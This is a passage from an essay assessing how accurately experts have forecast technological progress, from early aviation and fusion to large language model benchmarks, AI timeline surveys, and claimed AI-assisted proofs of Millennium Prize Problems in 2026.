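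The geometry is correct, but lift also grows with the square of speed, so the larger machine can stay up by flying about 41% faster, or less if its structure is made lighter. Newcomb understood that speed kept an aeroplane up, but in a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024), he asked how the pilot could ever stop, since a machine that slowed down would fall "a dead mass".

He published this eight weeks before the Wrights' first powered flight. The brothers had already completed hundreds of glides, and Wilbur had lectured on their experiments and published the lecture in an engineering journal. The case supports another of Yudkowsky's points, that progress depends on what the best-informed people know, while most commentators judge with much less knowledge.

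Newcomb's most famous line, that heavier-than-air flight is "unpractical and insignificant, if not utterly impossible", may not be his. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Simon Newcomb* reports no known original source and asks readers to supply one. He did write that no possible combination of known substances, machines and forces could carry people long distances through the air. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quotes this claim in a report on an airman who had just flown between those cities. The prediction was wrong even with the qualifier "known", because the Wrights built their aeroplane from spruce, cotton cloth and a petrol engine.

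The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke named the two kinds of mistake in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). A "failure of nerve" occurs when a forecaster has all the relevant facts but won't accept the conclusion they support, and Newcomb is one of Clarke's examples. A "failure of imagination" occurs when the vital fact is still undiscovered and the forecaster doesn't allow that it might exist. Clarke places Rutherford in this second group. More careful analysis can correct a failure of nerve, but the only defence against a failure of imagination is to assign some probability to methods nobody has thought of, as Rutherford seems to have done by 1936.

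### Forecasts that came too early

Experts have made equally famous mistakes by expecting breakthroughs too soon. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who later won the Nobel prize in economics, wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. In 1958 he and his colleague Allen Newell had forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took nearly forty. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as expecting a machine with the intelligence of an ordinary person before the end of the decade. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him, so the quotation deserves about as much caution as Newcomb's unsourced line.

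Nuclear fusion has the longest record of missed dates. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that scientists would learn to release fusion energy in a controlled way within two decades. In 1976 American government planners drew up several possible budgets for magnetic fusion. The planners expected the largest to produce a demonstration reactor in about 1990 and a more modest one to produce it in about 2005, and they warned that the smallest might never produce one. In 1980 Congress passed a law that aimed for a demonstration plant around 2000, but it never provided the money the law called for.

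The plan's early dates are hard to score because they depended on funding that never came. Actual spending fell well below what most of the 1976 budgets assumed. Anyone who quoted 1990 as an unconditional prediction was wrong, but it is impossible to say whether the planners were wrong about what the money would have achieved.

Later programmes had more settled funding and still ran late. When governments agreed in 2006 to build ITER, an experimental reactor in France, its managers expected first plasma in 2016. They now plan to start research operations in 2034. The machine will be more complete by then than it would have been at first plasma under the original plan, so the two dates don't mark quite the same event, but the expected start moved back about 18 years between 2006 and 2024. The National Ignition Facility in California, which fires lasers at fuel pellets, aimed for ignition by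 2012. It succeeded in December 2022, about ten years late, when a pellet released more energy than the lasers delivered to it, although the lasers drew far more from the grid. Private fusion and self-driving companies have also missed dates they promised.

### Why the stories give no error rate

Stories about experts' mistaken predictions don't show how often experts are wrong, because people collected them for being wrong. People can also choose from these stories to argue either that experts are too cautious or that they are reckless.

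Suppose experts make 1,000 forecasts that something won't happen within twenty years. Suppose also that later writers remember one in five of the wrong forecasts, because a failure makes a good story, and one in 200 of the correct ones.

| True error rate | Failures remembered | Successes remembered | Failures as a share of remembered forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 4.5 | 82% |
| 30% | 60 | 3.5 | 94% |
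| 50% | 100 | 2.5 | 98% |

The forecasts people remember would look nearly the same whether experts were wrong a tenth of the time or half the time. Estimating the true error rate from them would require knowing how often people forget correct and incorrect forecasts, which nobody records.

Yudkowsky's essay contains a correct pessimistic forecast that few people now repeat. At a conference, he asked a panel of AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were confident nobody could do in the next two years. One answered that no system would score 80% to 90% on Winograd schemas, short puzzles that require working out what a pronoun refers to. Yudkowsky suggested that the forecaster might be getting nervous, but the best systems were still at about 70% when the two years ran out. Researchers reached about 90% within another year, so the forecast, though correct, would have been a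 poor guide to the following year.

The record of failed forecasts can also make experts look more optimistic than they were. Simon's prediction failed in 1985, but a 1965 forecast that such machines would arrive in 2100 can't yet be shown to be too early. The long-range forecasts that critics can already mark as failures are therefore mostly those with near dates. If a technology hasn't arrived, every failed forecast of its arrival was too optimistic, whatever experts as a whole believed.

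### Studies that start from the forecasts

A fair count requires collecting forecasts before looking at how they turned out, and then scoring all of them. The best-known attempt for human-level AI is *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, which took 95 dated predictions from a collection of statements going back to 1950. More than a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction, which suggests that people tended to choose a comfortable interval whatever the year.

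Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. Other writers have often repeated this result, but it came from a spreadsheet error. In 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts pointed out that the column they had read as marking experts actually recorded how each person had arrived at the prediction, and they agreed. Their data show that AI forecasts have clustered suspiciously, but don't show that expertise is useless.

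In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed one hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Richard Albright had a panel judge each forecast. The panel judged fewer than half of them correct overall, but about 80% of those on computers and communications. If "very likely" meant about 90%, the list was badly overconfident outside those fields.

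Kahn and Wiener listed only things they expected to happen, so their failures can only be innovations that came late or never came. A reviewer can't tell from such a list how many important inventions it left out.

Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, asked experts to assess predictions made in the 1990s about the armed forces of about 2020. The predictions were fairly accurate overall, and again significantly more so for gathering and processing information than for technologies with physical effects, such as weapons. A plausible reason is that forecasters of computing could extrapolate from Moore's law, although they could not have used it to predict when a program would be able to reason.

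Shannon Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, compared a few hundred forecasts from many fields. Of the nine characteristics they tested, only a forecast's method and time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Short-range forecasts beat long-range ones, and quantitative methods beat expert opinion on when an event would happen. Experts did better on whether it would happen at all. Forecasters put events too late about as often as too early, which is evidence against a general bias in either direction.

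Within a single field, errors can still run mostly in one direction. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, Jing Meng and colleagues (2021) checked experts' past cost forecasts for six energy technologies against actual costs in 2019, and did the same for simple models that extended past costs by time or by cumulative production. The models' ranges contained the true cost much more often than the experts' did, and their central forecasts were closer. But nearly all the forecasts from both groups underestimated how far costs would fall. In Farmer and Lafond's much broader set of cost records, long-range errors ran the other way, with progress somewhat slower than their extrapolations. So the underestimates in energy probably reflect what happened in that industry, where governments subsidised new technologies on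 a large scale, and forecasters shouldn't expect the same pattern in other fields.

None of these studies directly measures how often a technology leaps ahead of its own trend, which is the possibility that worries people about AI. In 2020, Grace's team at AI Impacts published an investigation of nearly 40 historical trends, such as the size of ships and the power of explosives for their weight. About a third of the trends had at least one clear jump that delivered, in one step, at least 100 years of progress at the earlier pace. The first transatlantic telegraph cable produced such a jump in the speed of messages, and the first nuclear weapons did so in explosive power.

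That proportion is too high for technology in general, because the team looked mainly for trends that people suspected of having jumped. Many of the trends also ran for centuries, and clear large jumps occurred about once per thousand years of recorded trend. Even that rate comes from a sample selected for suspected jumps. The team also measured surprise against past trends, not against what experts predicted. The physicists who built the first nuclear weapons expected a vast increase in explosive power, which nobody could have predicted from the trend in earlier explosives.

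The systematic record therefore supports wide error bars on long-range forecasts, and wider ones where there is no cost or performance trend to base them on. It doesn't support a general rule that experts are too cautious, though recent revisions to AI forecasts hint that they may be in that field. As Sarma and colleagues note, the survey median for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, and it moved another five years earlier in the next round. Forecasters who use all their evidence should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, so a long run of revisions in the same direction would suggest that they were reacting too slowly. Two revisions are too few to establish that, although forecasters in a 2022 tournament also expected AI to reach some near-term milestones later than it did.

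## Were large language models a breakthrough that experts failed to foresee?

Large language models offer the most direct test of whether AI specialists react too slowly. Developers train these systems on huge amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), then train them further to follow instructions. OpenAI released GPT-3, an early large model, in 2020, but most of the public first encountered the technology through ChatGPT, released in November 2022.

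Foreseeing large language models meant answering three separate questions: whether training ever larger networks on ever more text would work, which abilities would result and when, and how many people would use them and what they would pay. A few people expected the method to work. Most forecasters, including some with excellent records on other subjects, expected the abilities years later than they came. Their forecasts of practical use were mixed.

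### Competition mathematics

In the summer of 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, ran a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on four tests by 30 June in each of the next four years. Two of the tests, MATH and MMLU, were for language models. MATH has problems from American high-school competitions, and the best system at the time solved about 7% of them. MMLU has multiple-choice questions from academic and professional exams, and GPT-3 had scored 44% on it.

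| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Both language results fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us*, a review by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, adds that the forecasters thought any MATH score above 20% was extremely unlikely. When they predicted 52% on MATH by 2025, Steinhardt wrote that he wasn't sure the top of his own range would have included even 50%.

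The size of the 2022 miss was partly due to luck. Google's researchers published the paper on Minerva, the model that scored 50%, one day before the deadline. The best published score until then was about 7%, so if the contest had closed two days earlier, the forecasters would have looked too optimistic. The longer-range forecast was wrong regardless of this timing, since AI reached the level they expected in 2025 about three years early.

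"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" had given a reason to expect slow progress. It reported that accuracy rose very slowly as models grew, and concluded that substantial progress would need better algorithms as well as larger models. This was partly right. Minerva was very large, but Google's team also trained it on extra mathematical text, had it write out its reasoning, and took the most common answer from many attempts. It took other researchers about 18 months to get past the obstacle the paper had identified.

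Forecasters improved quickly after seeing this happen. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, scored the predictions that he and others made in summer 2022 for June 2023. The MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result, 86.4%, at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better than he did, while Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU. Steinhardt had listed the likely sources of improvement and estimated how much each would add. He thinks this approach was mostly sound, although he forgot that newer models would also train on more data.

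One participant in the Hypermind contest commented under Steinhardt's article that he had skipped the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's score many months before the public did. Some of what surprised outside forecasters was therefore already known inside a company.

### Surveys before and after ChatGPT

Researchers as a group were surprised too, judging by the AI Impacts surveys. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that the first three rounds used nearly identical questions, which makes their answers comparable. Portfolio gives the median year for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in all four:

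| Survey round | Median year for HLMI | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The forecast date moved by two years in the six years before ChatGPT, then by 17 years in the two and a half years after the 2022 survey. Some of the change between 2022 and 2023 may reflect who answered, because AI Impacts went from inviting authors at two venues to inviting them at six. But it used six venues again in 2024, and the date still moved another five years.

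The surveys also covered 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry and writing a school essay. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded these forecasts in 2023 and found the 2016 panel's errors well balanced, with six milestones arriving earlier than its median forecast and six later. The panel had predicted the school essay for 2023, the year he judged that AI managed it. However, Planned Obsolescence notes that AI progressed more slowly than the panel expected in games and robotics, and faster in language and programming.

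The 2022 panel did much worse. By the time Alexander graded the forecasts, AI had reached nine of the milestones, all earlier than the panel's median forecast. The panel had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening so early. AI had reached three before the survey began, including beating professional poker players in 2019. ChatGPT reached five more about three months after the survey closed, while the panel's median forecasts for those had ranged from four to ten years.

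The count of nine early and none late exaggerates the bias, because almost none of the panel's forecasts had come due by 2023. A milestone forecast for 2027 could arrive early by then, but it couldn't yet be late. The eight extreme misses are harder to excuse. Excluding the three milestones that had already happened leaves 29, and fewer than three of those should have arrived before the date by which the panel gave them a 10% chance of arriving. At least five did, but because a single system accounts for five, they are closer to one large surprise than to five separate ones.

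Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a number of years that sounded suitable for a hard problem, whatever year it was. If so, the forecast date should move one year later each year. Between 2016 and 2022, the median milestone's forecast date moved three years later, about half the shift this theory predicts. The 2016 panel may have looked accurate partly because its habitual answer of "about six years" happened to fit.

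### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and biology, who made forecasts and then tried to persuade each other. By the middle of 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* tournament reports the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened in AI:

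| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same improvements in language models lay behind all four outcomes, so anyone who underestimated those improvements would miss on every row. Multiplying the probabilities would give the whole set a chance of about 1 in 32,000 based on the superforecasters' estimates and about 1 in 500 based on the experts', but that calculation is valid only if the outcomes are independent. The table is strong evidence that both groups made one important mistake about AI, but much weaker evidence about their judgment in general.

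Forecasters in the same tournament made the opposite mistake about climate technology, overestimating its progress. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million, so the median forecasts were too high by factors of 32 and 60.

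AI and climate experts both expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Across all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate, so the experts' advantage on AI may reflect a general optimism about their own subjects as much as insight into language models.

Individual forecasters in both groups easily beat educated members of the public. They didn't beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but even the median didn't beat the rule that extended the trend. As the Forecasting Research Institute points out, the questions favoured simple rules, because many concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. On the AI questions, anyone who assumed no change would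 have been badly wrong.

Debate didn't always make forecasts more accurate either. The tournament asked how much the most expensive training run would cost by 2030. According to a comment under Planned Obsolescence's review, the experts began with much higher figures than the superforecasters and lowered them after discussion. Both groups ended at roughly $100 million to $180 million. Altman said GPT-4 had already cost more than $100 million, so the low end of the 2030 forecast was out of date within a year.

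### Forecasts since 2025

The forecasters on the LEAP panel knew about ChatGPT, the olympiad and in some cases the earlier tournament, so they had good reason to correct for past caution. The panel's early waves included a question about FrontierMath, a test of problems that might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert expected the best AI system to score 75% by 2030, and 23% of experts expected at least 90%. The median member of the public expected a score of 50%.

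AI passed all of those figures within about a year. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Benjamin Todd, a writer who joined the panel in August 2025, had publicly argued that AGI might come by 2030, yet his forecast for the end of 2026 was only 32%.

Epoch AI, the research group that runs FrontierMath, has since revised the set of problems, so the later scores come from a somewhat different test. OpenAI also paid for the test's development and has exclusive access to some of the problems. Both facts complicate the comparison, but neither seems enough to explain a gap of about four years between forecast and result.

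In late 2025, the median expert forecast that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% at the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, and Todd gives a score of 53% by the end of 2025.

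A reader's comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's article notes that the hard section then contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems between them. With so few problems, a score of five is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%. The forecast for 2030 was still too low, but the test can't show by how much.

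The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to forecast METR's measure of the length of software task that AI can complete with 80% success. They forecast 3.4 hours for the end of 2026. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey began in April, and by May it had nearly reached 3.4. The institute also asked when it would reach eight hours. The median answer was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public.

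Some forecasters were close to right on benchmarks. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, surveyed 421 people about what would happen in 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the results. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were slightly too high on a test of fixing software faults (forecast 88%, result 80.9%) and too low on a cybersecurity test (forecast 62%, result 82%). Most had found the survey through the Digest's newsletter and social media posts, and half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. They were also forecasting only one year ahead, and while the survey was open, OpenAI's o3 model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%.

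Forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue but were more accurate about the wider economy. The AI Digest's respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2025, but the total was $30.4 billion. Todd reports that superforecasters expected $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026, which the two had passed by July. He adds that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

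The share of work done with AI's help fell between these extremes. Most LEAP forecasters expected about 4% by the end of 2025, and Todd gives the result as 5.7%. But the survey gave the share in late 2024 as 2%, an estimate that economists later revised to about 4.1%. The forecasters had therefore expected the share to double in about a year, when it grew by roughly 40%. Their forecast was too low, even though they overestimated the growth, because their starting figure was too low.

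Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought in percentage points, even though a rise from 2% to 4% may represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Many test scores follow an S-shaped curve, in which the odds of a correct answer grow by a steady factor. If a system starts at 7% and the odds multiply by 2.7 each year, its score rises to 17%, 35%, 60% and 80% over four years. Someone who saw only the first ten-point gain and extended it in a straight line would expect 47% in the fourth year.

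### Who expected it

The people who expected rapid progress had mostly based their forecasts on computing power, while many sceptics had focused on what AI still couldn't do. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that AI tends to improve as fast as researchers get better hardware. He estimated the brain's processing power by comparing the retina with computer vision programs, and concluded from the trend in computing costs that cheap machines would match it in the 2020s.

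Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, reasoned in a similar way from about 2000. At the end of 2011 he wrote on his blog that his forecast for human-level AI was unchanged, with 2025 as the most likely year and a mean of 2028. Nobody can score that forecast yet, and 2025 passed without general agreement that such a system existed. But it was a better guide to what AI could do in the early 2020s than the median of 2061 that researchers gave five years later.

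Neither man described a language model. They foresaw only that more computation would somehow produce more ability. We also remember them because later events fit their predictions. Herbert Simon was just as confident in 1965 and was wrong, and Moravec himself wrote in 1988 that a supercomputer would have human-level power by 2010. Supercomputers did reach his estimate of the brain's computing power by then, but nobody knew how to program them to think like a person.

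The evidence became much more specific in 2020. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models of different sizes and measured each one's loss, which is its average error in predicting the next token. When data and training time were ample, the loss *L* depended on the number of adjustable values in the network, *N*, roughly as

L = (N₀/N)^0.076

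where N₀ is a constant. Each tenfold increase in *N* cuts the loss by about 16%. To see what this means, take a model that typically gives the correct next token a probability of 10%. A model ten times larger would give it about 14%, and one a hundred times larger about 20%. The researchers found similar rules for the amount of data and computation, and the one for computation held over more than seven powers of ten. GPT-3, which came out a few months later, continued the trend with only a small departure. Anyone who read these papers had published evidence that larger models would keep getting better at predicting text.

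In her 2020 biological anchors report for Open Philanthropy, Cotra used this kind of reasoning to forecast when AGI would arrive. She estimated how much computation it would take to train AGI, using comparisons with the human brain and other biological quantities. She then projected how much computation a developer could afford each year, allowing for cheaper chips, larger budgets and better algorithms. Her median estimate for when developers could afford enough computation was the early 2050s.

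Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Cotra's inputs with later data. Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how fast computation would get cheaper, so she more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. But she greatly underestimated progress in algorithms. She assumed that improvements would let developers get about 30% more from the same computation each year, while the later estimate is about 200%. Over five years, her rate gives a 3.7-fold gain and the later rate gives a 243-fold gain, so this error alone would make her figure too low by a factor of 65.

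She had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved about every 16 months, a 68% gain in efficiency each year. She then assumed a slower rate, because researchers can improve faster on a narrow test than on a broad goal that nobody can yet measure. Efficiency doubled about half as often in the study as in the later estimate, and her adjustment roughly halved that rate again. She warned readers that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

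The effect on the date can be large. Suppose the computation needed is ten billion times what is available, and that spending and hardware together multiply the available computation by 3.6 each year, as they did in the early 2020s. Closing the gap takes about 15 years with Cotra's assumption about algorithms and about ten with the later estimate. Both periods are too short, because no company can raise its spending at that pace for long. Even so, a forecaster who understands the method perfectly can still be wrong by years because of one neglected input.

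Astral Codex Ten calls Cotra's date no longer plausible, and she moved it to 2040 in 2022. But the LEAP experts' median in spring 2026 was 2050, close to her original date.

### Why the loss was predictable and the abilities weren't

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic pointed out that a developer could predict a model's loss before training it, but not what the model would be able to do. For example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit addition problems right. A version with 13 billion got 8%, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%. Loss followed a smooth curve, which gave no sign of when addition would start to work.

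The loss is an average over a huge number of tokens, most of which have nothing to do with addition, so a model can get much better at addition while its loss barely changes. The loss is predictable for much the same reason that an insurer can predict its total claims without knowing which houses will burn.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected many similar cases. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that most of the jumps result from how researchers score the tests. More than 92% of the supposed cases in one large collection of tests appeared under either multiple-choice scoring or scoring that gave credit only for a perfect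 answer.

A little arithmetic shows how all-or-nothing marking can create a jump. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and the model must get every one right:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Accuracy on single tokens improves steadily from row to row, while the rate of fully correct answers stays near zero and then climbs quickly. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, or used enough questions to detect very low success rates, many of the jumps became smooth curves.

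Their result means forecasters can improve by tracking partial success before complete success appears. OpenAI did something like this for GPT-4. According to its technical report, the company predicted the final loss from models that used at most one ten-thousandth of the computation, and the success rate on a set of programming problems from models that used at most one-thousandth. But a forecaster has to choose the ability in advance and test it on a series of smaller models, which most people in surveys and tournaments do not have. And for many uses only a perfect answer counts. A sum with nine correct digits out of ten is still wrong, so the jump is real to the customer whatever its cause.

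### Does a missed benchmark refute a forecast for 2050?

Someone who expected AGI in 2050 and thought olympiad gold was ten years away has so far been wrong only about the olympiad. Benchmarks consist mostly of tidy tasks with clear answers, and a forecaster may expect rapid progress on them while doubting it will carry over to ordinary work. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued for AGI timelines of several decades because he thinks benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards it. In the AI Digest's survey, people who expected HLMI after 2030 forecast the year's results slightly better than those who expected it sooner, although the difference could easily be chance.

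This defence works only if the forecast did not assume that the benchmark would stay unsolved. Many long timelines are hard-problem estimates, which rest on a list of unsolved obstacles rather than a measured trend. If mathematical reasoning was on the list and was solved ten years early, the forecaster has to say how that changes the date. If three obstacles remain and researchers must overcome them one after another, solving the first ten years early makes the final date ten years earlier. If researchers can work on all three at once, the date depends on the slowest, and an early success on another may not change it.

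The LEAP panel's answers suggest that its members lean towards the second view. In mid-2025 and again in the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Between the two surveys, AI exceeded several of the panel's benchmark forecasts. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

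The 2022 tournament's results don't help much in judging whether that response was too small, because participants' short-range accuracy had no clear relation to their views on long-term risks. A more direct test comes in 2030, the deadline for a tournament question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written about advanced AI since the 1990s, will have affirmed that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by a likelihood ratio of 9, but if he doesn't, it will barely favour the superforecasters, by a ratio of about 1.09.

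## What happened to forecasts for famous mathematical problems in 2026?

Famous open problems in mathematics test estimates about hard problems more cleanly than benchmarks do, because they predate language models and a proof is either correct or not. The best-known list is the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. By the summer of 2026, mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. Between September and November, researchers using AI announced solutions to two more and to half of another.

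### The forecasts

In a December 2024 survey, AI Impacts asked AI researchers when AI would solve an unsolved problem of this rank. Todd gives their median answer as about 2054. In 2025 the LEAP panel answered an easier question, whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium problem by 2040. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gives a median forecast of 60%, with a quarter of experts below 30% and a quarter above 81%. Todd himself gave a 7% chance by December 2027. He names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who expected such a result. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

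Forecasters were still cautious late in 2026. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, superforecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. Häggström (2026) reports in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that the central Metaculus estimate for the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous of these problems, was 2035 only days before the proof. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the estimate had been in the 2040s in July. He thinks forecasters' real expectation was somewhat earlier than 2035, because many people on the site don't update their old forecasts.

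In October, Terence Tao of UCLA, one of the world's leading mathematicians, mentioned 2050 as a possible date for an AI-assisted proof, but two reports differ on what he said. Understanding AI says he speculated that the proof might come *in* 2050. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports him saying that people and AI might manage it *by* 2050, which allows for any earlier date. He made the remark in passing, so it should not be scored as a careful forecast.

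None of these forecasts ruled out a solution in 2026. A constant hazard rate gives a rough idea of how much room they left for one by September, when the first announcement came:

| Forecast | Implied hazard per year | Chance by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers: 50% by 2054 | 2.3% | 4% |
| LEAP, lower quartile: 30% by 2040 | 2.3% | 3% |
| LEAP, median: 60% by 2040 | 5.9% | 7% |
| LEAP, upper quartile: 81% by 2040 | 10.5% | 12% |

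The forecasters probably expected the yearly chance of a solution to rise as AI improved. If so, they assigned even less probability to a solution in the first two years. Still, events with a 7% chance do happen, and one early solution would have favoured the panel's optimistic quarter over its pessimistic quarter by a likelihood ratio of only about 4. The later results are harder to attribute to chance.

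### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. The Millennium problem is whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time. On 8 September, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model had found a case where the flow breaks down. The agents took 88 hours, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI anuncia la resolución del problema de Navier-Stokes mediante IA* (2026). That is about a century of uninterrupted work for a single agent. El Colombiano's *ChatGPT resolvió uno de los problemas más difíciles de las matemáticas* puts the computing cost at several million dollars.

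OpenAI published a 166-page paper and a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. An author writes a theorem and its proof as code, and a program checks that every step follows from the ones before. If the check succeeds, the theorem is true unless the checking software has a fault. People still have to confirm that the code states the theorem they intended to prove.

In OpenAI's result, a smooth external force acts on the fluid. The official statement of the problem allows such a force, so the result would settle the question as Clay posed it, but it doesn't show that a fluid can break down without one, as Unidivers' *Navier–Stokes* (2026) points out. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, claimed that stronger result on 20 November, also with heavy use of AI. Their proof relies on a numerical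 certificate that they had not yet released when Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported on it a few days later.

In October Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and two colleagues found that OpenAI's paper and its Lean code do not match. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, use a school-level example to explain how this can happen. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, because it equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked a chatbot to put into Lean a faulty proof that used the factors (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead. The chatbot returned a Lean proof with the correct factors, so the code passed the check even though the proof it was supposed to verify was wrong.

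They found similar gaps in OpenAI's work. In one estimate, the paper controls the first *m* derivatives of a solution using *m* + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem needs *m* + 5, so it is weaker, and its proof sums a different series. Elsewhere, the paper and the code differ in both the bound and the argument for it.

Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. So there is good reason to believe the theorem, but the Lean check doesn't show that the paper meant to explain it is correct. In early December, UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, citing the BBC, reported that people had not yet verified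 the Navier–Stokes result as confidently as the later Riemann proof.

### Hundreds of papers and half of Yang–Mills

On 6 October OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of open problems. Understanding AI counts 706 results and Häggström 722 manuscripts. These are claims, and many will take a long time to assess, but even if half of the results turned out to be wrong, more than 350 would remain. At a meeting at the Royal Society in London three weeks after the release, mathematicians complained that AI companies were flooding the field with papers that people could hardly read.

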